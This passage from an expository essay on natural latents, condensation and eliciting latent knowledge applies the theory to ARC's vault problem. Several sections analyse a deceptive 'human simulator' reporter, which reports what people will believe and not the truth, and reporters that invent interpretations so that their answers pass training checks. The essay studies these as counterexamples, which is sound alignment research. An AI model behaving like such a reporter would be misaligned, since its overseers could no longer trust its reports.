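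The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch usually has the same median, but may not if the coin is nearly fair. On average it leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. Roughly, a thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then about one bit. The theorem gives a bound of 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. By a standard inequality, someone who knew only the coin's bias could therefore guess the median with an error rate of at most 6%. The bound is loose because it counts the redundancy error twice, although the first batch has none. Counting each batch separately reduces it to 0.058 bits.

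The median is not a natural latent, because it does not mediate between the batches. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have around 900 too, and knowing that both medians are "heads" does not explain this. The example shows only that a mediator determines a redund.

The bound also depends on how people divide the data. With more than two observables, Wentworth and Lorell's bound gets worse as the number grows, so treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 gives a much better bound than treating them as 1,000 observables. In the earlier post's discussion of the same example, the die's bias, estimated with some uncertainty from the rolls, is approximately natural under a looser definition, which requires that the remaining rolls give the same information when one is left out. The exact average frequencies are not, because anyone who knows the exact totals and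 all the rolls but one can work out the missing roll. The totals therefore contain details that no other part of the data reveals. As a result, two latents that look almost identical can differ in whether the guarantee applies to them.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not establish that a natural latent exists in any particular domain. In the exact case, this can be checked with a table that has a row for each value of X₁, a column for each value of X₂, and a mark in each cell whose combination can occur. A natural latent exists when the marked cells fall into blocks that share no rows or columns, and X₁ and X₂ are independent within each block. The latent is the label of the block. If every combination can occur, the table is a single block, so a natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent, and it carries no information.

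So exact natural latents are rare, and interesting ones are usually approximate. Sometimes even an approximate one doesn't exist. For two single flips of a coin with unknown bias, the bias mediates between the flips, but one flip gives too little information about it, and the earlier post concludes that there is no good natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents in systems that lose most of their details but keep a few. If a process runs long enough that part of its state is almost certainly unchanged and the rest has been thoroughly mixed, the unchanged part should be an approximate natural latent between the beginning and the end. This matches Wentworth's earlier idea that the information conserved at each step in between is what travels far.

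A whole layer of a network can meet the requirement that Bob's latent mediate, but smaller parts may not. Suppose a network reads X₁, passes it through a series of layers and predicts X₂ as well as X₁ allows. Each layer must then contain all the information in X₁ that bears on X₂, so every layer mediates. A person's natural latent would be a function of a whole layer, but it need not correspond to any single neuron or direction in that layer.

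The theorem also doesn't identify the function or limit how complicated it is. Wentworth imagines a network that encrypts its inputs and decrypts its outputs. Its encrypted state still mediates, so a natural latent such as temperature is still a function of that state, but computing the function might require breaking the cipher. ARC's penalties on the reporter depend on the direct translator's length and running time, and the theorem doesn't limit either.

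People and a strong predictor also won't make the same predictions about everything. They need to agree only about the chosen observables, and people could choose ones they understand well. But the assumption that they agree is least likely to hold in the vault problem, which concerns plans whose results people would predict wrongly.

### Latents that contain noise

Wentworth and Lorell originally used a looser definition of redundancy, which requires only that once one observable is known, the other gives no further information about the latent. They call a latent that meets this condition and mediation a stochastic natural latent. If each observable also determines the latent, they call it deterministic. The temperature of a gas together with the result of an unrelated die roll is a stochastic natural latent over two chunks of the gas, but it isn't deterministic, because no measurement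 of the gas reveals the roll.

Noise weakens the guarantee because Bob cannot know Alice's die roll, so her latent can't be a function of his. In the March 2025 version of their paper, which used the looser definition, Wentworth and Lorell could guarantee only that Alice's latent was a random function of Bob's. Noise also allows part of Alice's latent to be a scrambled copy of a bit of X₁ that can be read only with a random bit in Bob's latent. The earlier post needed an extra condition to exclude such cases.

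The looser definition is more practical because a stochastic natural latent is relatively easy to look for in data, where it appears as three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to prove that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic one exists too. In the exact case this is simple, because the block label is deterministic and any noise can be discarded. A commenter on *$500 Bounty Problem*, an April 2025 post that offered a reward for the approximate case, suggested the same approach there, keeping the first bit of the latent, which holds most of the useful information, and discarding the later bits, which are mostly random.

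The approximate case was much harder. An August 2025 post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, gave a proof in which the error grew by a factor of about nine. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step, and nobody could repair it. In August 2026 Lorell announced a new proof, produced with the help of AI models in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some function of them has total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic latent. Another researcher, who had written his own formal statement of the conjecture before the announcement, confirmed that the proof settles his version too.

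With a factor of 1,771, the stochastic errors must total less than about 0.0006 bits to guarantee a deterministic latent with a total error below one bit. Contributors have since lowered the factor to 96, and Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true value is close to 2. If the factor is that small, finding stochastic natural latents in data would be nearly as good as finding deterministic ones. Lorell declined to write out the Lean proof in prose, so it gives little insight into why the result is true.

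### Agents whose predictions differ slightly

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample showing that nearly identical predictions do not always lead to nearly identical natural latents.

In one example, a communication channel receives a million random bits, X₁, and outputs a million bits, X₂. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies its input, while Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure, which is roughly the amount of evidence that would persuade either of them to switch. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, and Bob's is empty. Each latent satisfies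 the conditions for naturality to within about a billionth of a bit. With a longer message and a smaller probability, the latents would satisfy the conditions even more closely and differ by even more.

The post considers several remedies, including a different measure of distance, an additional requirement that a natural latent survive small updates, and building a latent by redrawing each observable from its distribution given the others. For latents built in this last way, a July 2024 addition to the post proves that similar predictions do lead to similar latents, but the bound grows with the number of observables, and the post calls it mediocre. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* deals with a related case, in which one latent has to work for several distributions at once. Its motivating question was what makes the redness of a marker the same property as the redness of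 a car.

Several commenters doubted that the counterexample matters much. One argued that Alice and Bob live in very different worlds and should have different concepts. Another thought that a realistic agent would keep both hypotheses, each with its own latent, instead of looking for one latent to cover the mixture. Watching both ends of the channel once would also settle the disagreement, since it would give about a million bits of evidence and 50 bits are enough to decide the question. The example is more worrying for events that people and a model have seldom or never observed, because their predictions could continue to differ there. A bound on average error also does little to limit errors on rare events.

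### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that all the observables share. Human concepts usually overlap in more complicated ways. Two photographs of spaniels have more in common than a photograph of a spaniel and one of a greyhound, but all three show dogs. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation covers this kind of structure. *Elementary Condensation* summarises the theory as claiming that there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are, and that any two agents who divide the data up well enough will agree on it.

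Condensation works with a set of latents, each attached to the group of observables that it helps to explain. Every observable must be recoverable from the latents attached to it. The score for any choice of observables is the total entropy of the latents attached to at least one of them, with each latent's entropy conditional on the latents above it. This score can't be lower than the entropy of the chosen observables. If it equals that entropy for every choice of observables, the condensation is perfect. *Condensation*, an introduction to the theory, contrasts this with Claude Shannon's information theory, which studies how to encode information when all of it has to be encoded. Condensation is also concerned with whether one can describe any part of the data without bringing in much about the rest.

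Suppose X₁ consists of two fair random bits, S and A, and X₂ consists of S and a third bit, B. If S is attached to both observables, A to X₁ alone and B to X₂ alone, then describing X₁ takes two bits, describing X₂ takes two, and describing both takes three. These are the lowest possible totals. If one latent attached to both observables held all three bits, describing X₁ alone would take three bits. The better arrangement isolates S, which is also the natural latent.

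*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) applies the score to 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters of the same shape, arranged in two groups. A model that generates the points one after another scores well on the full set but badly on a single late point, because describing that point requires all the earlier ones. A model that generates everything from one block of random numbers has the same problem. A model with one latent for the shape, one for each group's centre and one for each cluster's centre scores well on most choices of points. Its scores aren't perfect, because the exact centre of a cluster can't be determined from a single point.

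By the agreement theorem, if two condensations of the same observables are perfect, each bundle of latents in one is a function of the corresponding bundle in the other. A bundle consists of a latent and all the latents attached to larger groups of observables that include its own. The individual latents may still differ. For example, one model could store the position of a cluster directly, while another stores its distance from the centre of its group. Neither number alone determines the other, but either one does when combined with the group's centre. Eisenstat's more general theorem covers imperfect condensations, where some information may have ended up in neighbouring concepts. One agent's bundle can then be approximately recovered from a slightly larger bundle of the other's.

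Natural latents are a special case of this theory. Given a natural latent, one can build a condensation by attaching it to all the observables and giving each observable its own latent for the remaining details. Conversely, an approximate condensation yields a weak natural latent for any group of observables, meaning a latent that can still be worked out when any one observable in the group is left out. It yields an ordinary natural latent when the group has no finer shared structure.

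For translation, this suggests matching a human concept together with the broader concepts it depends on, rather than looking for a single matching variable. But both condensation and the theorem about Alice and Bob take the division into observables as given, and that division affects which concepts result. *Condensation and Relevance* gives an example from a version of the theory that measures the length of descriptions instead of entropy. Recording one coin flip takes a whole bit even if the coin lands heads 99.999% of the time, so if each flip is a separate observable, a latent for the coin's bias doesn't shorten the description. If each observable is a batch of flips, the latent becomes useful. The post calls this an "unfortunate blemish" in the theory.

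### Criticism of the mathematics

The best-known criticisms concern the theorems Wentworth proved before he and Lorell developed natural latents. Nate Soares had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment. He hoped that human concepts would resemble energy, which even a superintelligence has to use when it can't track every particle in a gas. But he thought Wentworth's results did not support the informal claims Wentworth drew from them.

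One result that Soares examined concerns an infinite collection of variables. Repeatedly redrawing one variable at a time, given the values of the others, destroys most of the information in the collection. The information that survives is supposed to account for every link between one part of the collection and variables far from it. Soares constructed an infinite example that behaved differently from its finite approximations. He objected that the world contains finitely many windows, so a theorem that holds only for infinitely many variables can't explain why people have a concept of a window.

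Another result generalised the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem from statistics. Roughly, it shows that if a short summary of some data captures everything the data reveal about a hidden quantity, the data must follow a particular kind of distribution. Soares replied that this assumes the short summary exists, when the question was why such summaries exist and how to find them. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap and that he had not been paying enough attention to it.

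The work on natural latents answers the first objection. The theorem about Alice and Bob needs only two observables and has explicit error bounds, and the earlier post had listed the handling of approximation as one of the main missing pieces. The second objection still has force, because the theorem assumes the redundancy condition much as the earlier result assumed a summary. Wentworth and Lorell can prove a lot about a natural latent if one exists, but the theorem does not show whether windows or trees have one. Soares also guessed that any definition loose enough to include windows would allow a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which ones it used. Natural latents over the same observables agree with each other, but the theorem does not guarantee that two minds attend to the same observables.

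In *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reconstructed the earlier theorems and wrote out formal proofs of several of them. They argued that some of the agenda's central claims had no theoretical support, and doubted that the theoretical approach was a good way to find out whether different minds converge. Wentworth largely accepted the point about missing support. He had assumed, from his intuitions about physics, that the information that survives over long distances would fit into a few dimensions, and he conceded that this was unproven and arguably false in general. He also defended his informal style, arguing that researchers who don't yet know the right formal definitions should sketch their ideas at the level of precision they have reached.

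That concession affects Wentworth's abstractability claim, which requires summaries to be much smaller than the systems they describe. The later theorem does not require this. Alice's million-bit message is a natural latent even though it is as large as the observable it summarises. A concept could therefore be guaranteed to translate and still be far too large for a person to hold in mind.

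## Why a translation that fits all the evidence can still be wrong

The theorem about Alice and Bob guarantees that a translation exists for some concepts, but it doesn't show how to recognise it. In practice, people would label examples and look for a translation that agrees with the labels, but usually far too many translations agree to tell which one is right.

### Counting the readings

Suppose a predictor describes the world with 20 latent variables, each either on or off, so it has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible states. A reading of "the diamond is in the room" assigns a yes or a no to every state. If people correctly label 1,000 of the states, the other 1,047,576 could each be a yes or a no, so 2^1,047,576 different readings fit every label. For any unlabelled state, exactly half of those readings give a yes, so the labels alone give no information about the unlabelled states.

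Labels start to help once the list of candidate readings is limited. Suppose the correct reading is one of at most 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, perhaps because people know it can be written in 100 bits. If they label 1,000 states drawn at random, there is at most a 2¹⁰⁰ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ probability, or about 2 in 10¹⁶, that any candidate that is wrong about more than a tenth of all states fits every label.

This standard calculation assumes that the correct reading is on the list and that people label a random sample of the states in which they will use the reading. The second assumption fails for the vault, because people can label only the situations they understand and they need the reading for the ones they don't.

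### Interpretations that make the teacher's answers true

According to *ELK Thought Dump*, a post on eliciting latent knowledge, the central problem is semantics, or how to ascribe meaning. The post describes the common view that beliefs are like a map, which needs a scale and a key to relate it to the territory. A reporter could have an accurate map but the wrong key.

An argument published on the Alignment Forum uses ideas from logic to make this more exact. In logic, an interpretation matches the words of a language to objects, and a sentence is true or false only under some interpretation. In this argument, the human teacher's answers are the sentences, and the objects come from the predictor's internal state. Training then searches for an interpretation that makes the answers true. The intended interpretation matches "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds, but a scrambled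 one might match it to the representation of eggs and change what the other words refer to so that the answers still come out true. If the teacher makes mistakes, a scrambled interpretation may fit the answers better than the intended one.

Asking more questions would expose many scrambled interpretations, since diamonds and eggs usually differ in ways the answers would reveal. But an interpretation that makes a set of sentences true also makes everything that follows from them true, so a new question can't rule out any remaining interpretation if its answer follows from earlier answers.

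A reporter could also produce scrambled interpretations systematically. It would work out what the teacher would say, as a human simulator does, and then construct an interpretation under which that answer is true. This second step is possible in principle, because Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes it true. The reporter's answers would always be true under its own interpretation, so rewarding honesty in that narrow sense would not remove it. It might use a different interpretation for each question.

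Hilary Putnam made an earlier version of this argument, known as the model-theoretic argument, in the late 1970s. He imagined a theory that passes every test people could apply. If the world contains enough objects, some way of matching the theory's words to those objects makes the theory true, and Putnam asked what could make that match the wrong one. Adding that "cat" refers to whatever causes people to say "cat" doesn't help, because "refers" and "causes" can be reinterpreted too. David Lewis replied in the 1980s that some properties are more natural than others and that a correct interpretation favours them. The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests a similar reply for AI models. If a predictor has a limited stock of summaries and people use the same ones, a scrambled interpretation has to be built from arbitrary pieces of them, which may make it detectable.

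People can also look inside a neural network, which gives them more to work with than Putnam's theorist had. One proposal in the Alignment Forum argument is to train the reporter to imitate experts who explain specified parts of the network, so that it has to use the network's structure. An acknowledged drawback is that the reporter would copy any mistake the experts made consistently. Another proposal is to follow each concept from the moment it appears in training. The name "Neptune" refers to a planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and speakers have passed it on since. Similarly, developers who are about to teach a network to recognise cats know roughly when to look for a new cat detector.

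### Maps powerful enough to fit anything

Inspecting the network narrows the choice of translation less than one might expect. A common method, causal abstraction, tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers train a map that rewrites a layer's activations (the numbers the layer computes) as new variables, and they assign some of those variables to one step of the algorithm. They run the network on one input, replace the chosen variables with their values from a second input, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. They make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

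Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, because under five assumptions a perfect map then exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. Three of the assumptions are mild for this purpose: the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are; the algorithm's steps can be laid out in the order of the network's layers; and the network solves the task. The proof relies mainly on the other two. Different inputs must always produce different activations, so an unlimited map can recognise the input and do the algorithm's computation itself. And in every layer, some activations must lead to each possible output, so the map can always choose activations that make the network give the required answer.

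The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find one by training. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to decide whether it was true that either both pairs matched or neither did. Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, matched the network to two plausible algorithms well in early layers and much worse in the third. This difference seemed to show where the network kept each variable. With a more flexible, non-linear map, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and the difference disappeared. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights. A third algorithm stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the non-linear map was too small for it.

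The other main test used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model had to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was 100% for models with random weights.

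These results show that a powerful reporter can score perfectly without revealing anything about the predictor. But when Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that had not appeared in its training data, its accuracy was low. A map that had found the model's own variable for word order should work whichever names fill the sentence. Testing on new kinds of cases can therefore catch at least some false maps, although the maps did generalise to new examples of the kind they had trained on.

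### Similar predictions, different concepts

A different hope is that two systems that make the same predictions must represent the world in the same way, which would make it unnecessary to search through maps. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied this for a large family of networks that includes language models such as GPT-2. Such a network turns an input x into a vector f(x), has a vector g(y) for each possible output y, and sets the probabilities by

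P(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

Some networks represent each input and each output as a vector, and an output is likely when its vector points the same way as the input's. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, then by an established theorem f(x) = A f′(x). Here f(x) and f′(x) are the two networks' vectors for input x, and A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input. If the vectors have 1,000 dimensions, 1,000 suitably varied inputs are enough to work out A and so to convert every other vector.

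The result does not hold when the two networks' predictions differ slightly. Nielsen and colleagues described a network in which each output's vector is an arrow from the centre of a circle, with the inputs that belong to that output clustered near it. They made a second network by shuffling the arrows around the circle and moving each cluster with its arrow. Both networks choose the same output for every input, but for some shuffles no linear map turns one set of input vectors into the other. Lengthening the arrows shrinks the probabilities of everything except the top answer towards zero in both networks, so their predictions become nearly identical. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001. Yet a measure of similarity between the input vectors, which equals 1 when they are linearly related, never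 rose above 0.001.

The disagreement is in the unlikely outputs, where it is easy to miss. For example, two networks may both give a high probability that a photograph shows a cat, but differ on whether "chair" or "spaceship" is the more likely alternative. Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In one network, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, while in another with almost the same test loss, they lay between automobiles and horses. This is weaker evidence than the simulation because the two networks' predictions were not especially close, with a divergence of about 1.1, and the researchers had restricted the vectors to two dimensions, which leaves few ways to place ten classes.

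Nielsen and colleagues also found a stricter measure of the distance between predictions that does limit how far the representations can differ. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so it also reflects differences among very unlikely outputs. If the distance is ε and the vectors have M dimensions, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε. This limit is uninformative when it is 1 or more, so with 1,000 dimensions, ε would have to be below 0.0005. The CIFAR-10 networks had a distance of about 1.55, far too large for the limit to be useful.

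Near-equal predictions are therefore poor evidence of near-equal concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's example of the two agents who disagree about a communication channel leads to a similar conclusion. The stricter measure isn't much use for comparing a person with a predictor, because nobody can say whether an absurd outcome has a probability of 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹². But the counterexamples show what can happen, and ordinary training may avoid the worst of them. On an artificial classification task, networks with wider layers had more similar predictions and representations. The theory covers only the last layer of networks of the same type, and whether anything comparable holds for earlier layers is unknown.

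### Where the extra information would come from

A group of researchers who responded to the vault report took the opposite approach. They supposed that somebody had an automatic method for turning a predictor and a set of easy, correctly labelled cases into a reporter. The reporter had to never answer yes when the truth was no, though it could wrongly answer no, and it had to answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

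These demands are stronger than they sound, because a method that meets them can be used repeatedly. The new yes is certain to be correct, so people can add it to the easy set, train another predictor and run the method again. Combining reporters that never give a false yes produces another reporter that never does. If a suitable predictor can always be found, the process can stop only when every case has the right answer. A few labels about ordinary situations would then have determined how the concept applies in every case, and the researchers asked where the extra information had come from.

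The researchers thought that choosing the right translation would require some information about human values. Suppose a robotic surgeon turns a dog into its own mirror image. Every organ is healthy, but the dog will starve because its body can no longer use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond is as good as the original. Moving or rotating either one would be harmless. Labels from ordinary surgery and ordinary vaults would not show that reflection matters for "healthy" but not for "the diamond is in the vault". The researchers suspected that no automatic method could guarantee the right answer, but had no proof.

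Commenters found several gaps in the argument. One pointed out that endless progress need not lead to a complete answer. An essay classifier could improve forever by learning to ignore one more trailing space each time, without learning anything about what essays mean. The researchers agreed that they might need to require a method to solve some share of the remaining cases. Another noted that small errors accumulate. If one new label in 1,024 is wrong, half a million rounds would add about 500 false labels.

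Others objected that repetition cannot create information, because a learner that has already drawn every justified conclusion from its data gains nothing from labels it generated itself. The researchers agreed, but replied that it was still unclear how much information the original data contained. One commenter traced the apparent gain to the researchers' own assumption that, for every enlarged easy set, someone could find a predictor whose internal computation was close to the intended concept. If the cases include ones where the meaning of the question depends on human purposes, that assumption already contains the knowledge that repetition seemed to create.

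I think that objection succeeds against the puzzle as the researchers stated it.

The predictor supplies the information, having learned from far more data than the labels contain, and the labels only have to indicate which of its concepts people mean. Another commenter made a similar suggestion using an example of paragliding pilots. If every unlicensed pilot in the training data happens to be called John, Sarah or Kelly, a learner needs some reason to choose "unlicensed" over "has one of those names". It would have one if some concepts are more natural than others.

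One commenter argued that a reporter could also label unclear cases "ambiguous" instead of answering, and the vault's owner could then choose only plans that clearly keep the diamond safe. The researchers replied that recognising an unclear case may itself require knowing what people care about, as with the mirrored dog.

### What the constraints assume

Each way of narrowing the candidate translations relies on an assumption about the model. Preferring the simplest map assumes that the predictor already computes something close to the human concept, since otherwise the correct map may be longer than a false one. The original statement of the puzzle includes this assumption explicitly, because no simple map could extract the concept from a predictor that was just a giant lookup table.

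A linear map adds up weighted latents and compares the total with a threshold. Requiring the map to be linear cuts the number of possible readings of 20 on-or-off latents from 2^1,048,576 to at most 2⁴⁰⁰. But this assumes that the model stores the concept in that form. If the diamond is in the room exactly when only one of two latents is on, no linear reading is correct. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. In their language-model test, the accuracy of the linear map rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, which suggests that the map was tracking something real. They could not justify that intuition, though, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model.

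Earlier researchers faced the same trade-off with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe may memorise the answers, while a weak one may miss a property that the activations do encode. Researchers tried measuring how much a probe could memorise and penalising probes with longer descriptions, but they never agreed on how much complexity to allow.

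Causal tests assume that the concept affects something researchers can observe. In the vault, changing the predictor's variable for the diamond should change the predicted video when the camera works. Once a thief has replaced the camera's view with a picture, the diamond's location may make no difference to the video, so the test cannot distinguish between two readings that disagree only in such cases. A causal link between the predictor and the reporter's answers isn't enough either, because a reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed, as in the Alignment Research Center's example.

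Testing a map on unfamiliar cases exposed the false maps in the language-model experiment, and this method assumes the least about how the model stores its concepts. But it requires correct answers for those cases. The researchers had them because the sentences were simple enough for a short algorithm to compute the answers.

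## What shared concepts would change in the vault problem

The vault's owner can't test a translation on the plans that matter most, because the owner has no correct answers for them. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the predictor might have a concept of the diamond that matches the owner's. The owner could then look for that concept directly instead of choosing among all the translations that fit the labels.

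### Finding the diamond in the video

Wentworth has sketched how this could work. He treats the predictor as a probability distribution over what the camera will record, given the system's actions. Any concept found in that distribution is one the predictor's forecasts implicitly rely on, whether or not those forecasts are right.

The variables are the frames of the video. Suppose the diamond has a tiny scratch. Someone who sees the scratch in one frame can predict it in most of the others, so it belongs in the summary that makes the frames nearly independent. A detail that appears only in frames 192 and 193 does not belong there, because it doesn't help predict the rest of the video.

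Similarly, within a single frame, a few patches of wall reveal the lighting, and a few patches of the diamond reveal its position and orientation. Wentworth's concept of the diamond therefore has two parts: its shape and optical properties, which stay the same throughout the video, and its position and orientation, which can change from moment to moment. A higher-level summary connects the moments with a single relationship, which can be used to estimate the diamond's position in any frame from its positions in the previous two.

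Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera that shows a picture of a diamond. Wentworth argues that the picture is a different natural abstraction from the diamond unless it is a perfect copy. The owner could detect the switch by checking whether a scratch in the early frames would change the predictor's forecast for the later ones. Say the predictor initially gives a one-in-ten chance that the diamond is scratched. If the real diamond stays in view, a scratch in the first minute raises the chance of seeing one in the tenth minute to nearly one. If the plan is to put up a stock picture in the fifth minute, the chance stays at one in ten. The check works even if the picture would fool anyone watching, because it uses the predictor's whole distribution and not just the most likely video.

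A thief who films the diamond and then plays the recording would defeat this check, since the scratch appears in the recording too. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone removes a chair at 7:05 and replaces it with one chosen to look identical. They care whether the chair still looks the same at 7:06 because nothing happened to it or because somebody picked a good match. Wentworth's check catches careless substitutions, but the vault's search procedure favours plans that pass whatever checks the owner uses, and playing a recording is a fairly ordinary plan. The check can also raise a false alarm. If someone polishes the diamond halfway through the video, the early scratch stops predicting the later frames although the diamond is still there.

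### What the sketch leaves unsolved

Wentworth presented this as an outline of what an unfinished theory might eventually do, and he named several obstacles. The first is that finding the summary by repeatedly resampling parts of the video, given the rest, would take a great deal of computation for a realistic video.

Apart from cost, the biggest problem he saw was that this procedure produces a single summary in which the diamond, the wall and the lighting are mixed together, with no indication of which part describes which. He suggested redrawing some pixels more often than others. Information about the diamond is mostly in the pixels that show it, so redrawing those pixels more often should destroy that information sooner than information about the wall. The different rates of loss might then separate the concepts, though he had not worked out the mathematics. The later theory of condensation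 is aimed at much the same problem.

The main obstacle in the vault problem is that an efficient predictor may never compute what happens behind the screen, because it only has to predict what the camera will show, which is the screen. In that case, its internal state contains no answer about the diamond for a reporter to read.

Wentworth's remedy is to extract the predictor's knowledge of how objects move and use it to continue the simulation. If the diamond was at rest when the screen went up, the rule linking its successive positions implies that it stays there until something moves it. But the owner mainly needs to know what the thief does behind the screen, which is much harder to calculate. Training also doesn't reward the predictor for getting this right unless the result later shows up on camera, so the owner would be getting a new and largely untested forecast.

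Under ARC's rules, this case may not count as a failure, because the model lacks the information that would show the reporter's answer to be wrong. That makes the theoretical problem more manageable, but it doesn't help an owner whose diamond is gone. How often this situation would arise depends on what the predictor has to forecast. If guards later open the display case on camera, the predictor needs information about whether they will find a diamond inside.

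### How complicated the translation would be

Leo Gao, an AI alignment researcher, considered why eliciting a model's knowledge might be possible in practice even if no method works for every conceivable model. One possible reason was natural abstractions. If the predictor's concepts stay close to ours, there is a limit to how complicated the direct translator needs to be, even as the predictor grows.

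If the predictor has a single variable for whether the diamond is in the room, and that variable is one of a trillion, specifying it takes about 40 bits, because 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. A reporter that simulates a person from scratch needs a description of how people reason, which would surely take far more. A penalty on complexity would then favour the direct translator by a wide margin.

Gao's other possibility was that science might be easy enough for people, with AI help, to keep up with what the model knows. He pointed out that eliciting the model's knowledge would then save effort but would not let people do anything fundamentally new.

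Gao's main argument for natural abstractions was that language is full of human concepts, so a language model has a good chance of learning them. But he had become less optimistic. He argued that with unlimited computing power, the best way to predict a room would be to simulate every air molecule, so even models that share our concepts at some level of capability must eventually stop sharing them. The important question is whether models still share our concepts when they become dangerous. Gao thought this was possible but far from assured. He also warned that even if larger models turned out to have more natural concepts, the trend could reverse before models became dangerous.

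The argument about air molecules is weaker than it looks. No system inside the world can track every molecule in a room, and without perfect measurements of where the molecules start, the simulation would soon be useless anyway, so any real predictor has to summarise. But a more capable predictor could use summaries people haven't discovered, just as someone who has learned thermodynamics can make predictions that others can't. Gao's warning about trends still applies, since experiments on existing models can't show which summaries much more capable ones will use.

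### What the problem already assumes

*Core assumptions of ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge) says that ARC's problem already assumes the diamond is a natural abstraction for the predictor. ARC supposes that the predictor "knows" about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues do not define knowledge formally, but one sign they list is a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks the fact and helps the model perform well. The post argues that the predictor's ontology must therefore overlap with ours, however strange the rest of it is, and that the problem would otherwise be unsolvable.

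This is right about whether the feature exists, but ARC's criteria do not require the feature to be simple. It could be a complicated function of a billion internal values, and a complexity penalty fails in that case. The natural abstraction hypothesis helps with the problem only if it also implies that the feature is easy to find.

*Core assumptions of ELK* also raises the possibility that people and the predictor track the same object in different ways. For example, someone could track the footballer Lionel Messi with a hidden GPS device or by reading about him online. The GPS device is useful because he moves continuously, so his position now limits where he can be a minute later. The internet is useful because it has information about his matches and personal life. Both methods track the same man, but a rule for interpreting the GPS signal would not help someone interpret the news.

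While the camera works, a predictor might track the diamond by its appearance. Once the camera has been hacked, the predictor might instead track the diamond by reasoning about what thieves do. A reporter trained on ordinary cases could learn to read the appearance-based representation and keep relying on it after it stopped tracking the diamond.

### The counterexamples with a shared concept

If the hypothesis holds in a strong form, and the predictor has an easily read variable for whether the diamond is in the room, this would affect some of ARC's counterexamples more than others.

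| Method | Effect on the counterexample | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Train on easy cases that people can label | Unchanged | The direct translator and the human simulator still give the same answers |
| Get labels from a better-informed operator, or from people with AI help | Weakened | The labels still don't separate the reporters, but the bad reporter needs much more machinery than the translator |
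| Give people the best predictive model | Removed | The model keeps a usable concept of the diamond, so people can still label it |
| Penalise complexity or computation time | Weakened | Translation stays short and fast as the predictor grows, but reading a variable for people's beliefs could be just as easy |
| Penalise reading variables that the predictor computes late | Unchanged | What people will believe can still become certain before the theft does |
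| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | Unchanged, or worse | If predictors converge, the translator may work with many of them too |
| Check answers for consistency across situations | Weakened | Honest answers are cheap, so inventing a consistent story is less likely to save computation |
| Reward answers that depend on the predictor's internal state | Unchanged | Choosing a story at random still earns the reward |
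| Train a series of gradually more capable predictors | Removed while convergence lasts | Each new predictor uses the same concept |

A shared concept helps most with counterexamples that depend on translation being long or slow, and helps little when the two reporters behave alike for some other reason.

Some entries in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) prize contest show the same pattern. One proposal used a series of thefts in which the thief puts up a screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on, until the tenth screen goes up between two camera frames. A human simulator reports the first nine thefts, but its answer switches to "the diamond is safe" on the tenth, while a direct translator's answers barely change. Developers could therefore penalise sudden changes in a reporter's answers between similar situations. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores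 its beliefs as sentences, so that inserting the word "not" changes its internal state slightly but reverses the meaning. This could happen even with a shared concept, because two minds can store the same concept in very different ways.

Other entrants wanted to penalise reporters that read too many of the predictor's internal values. ARC replied that it may take fewer values to determine what people will believe than to determine what is true. A shared concept does help here, because the reporter can read one variable to find out whether the diamond is in the room. But if the predictor also has a variable for what people believe, the penalty gives the translator no advantage over a reporter that says what people will believe.

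### Human belief as a rival concept

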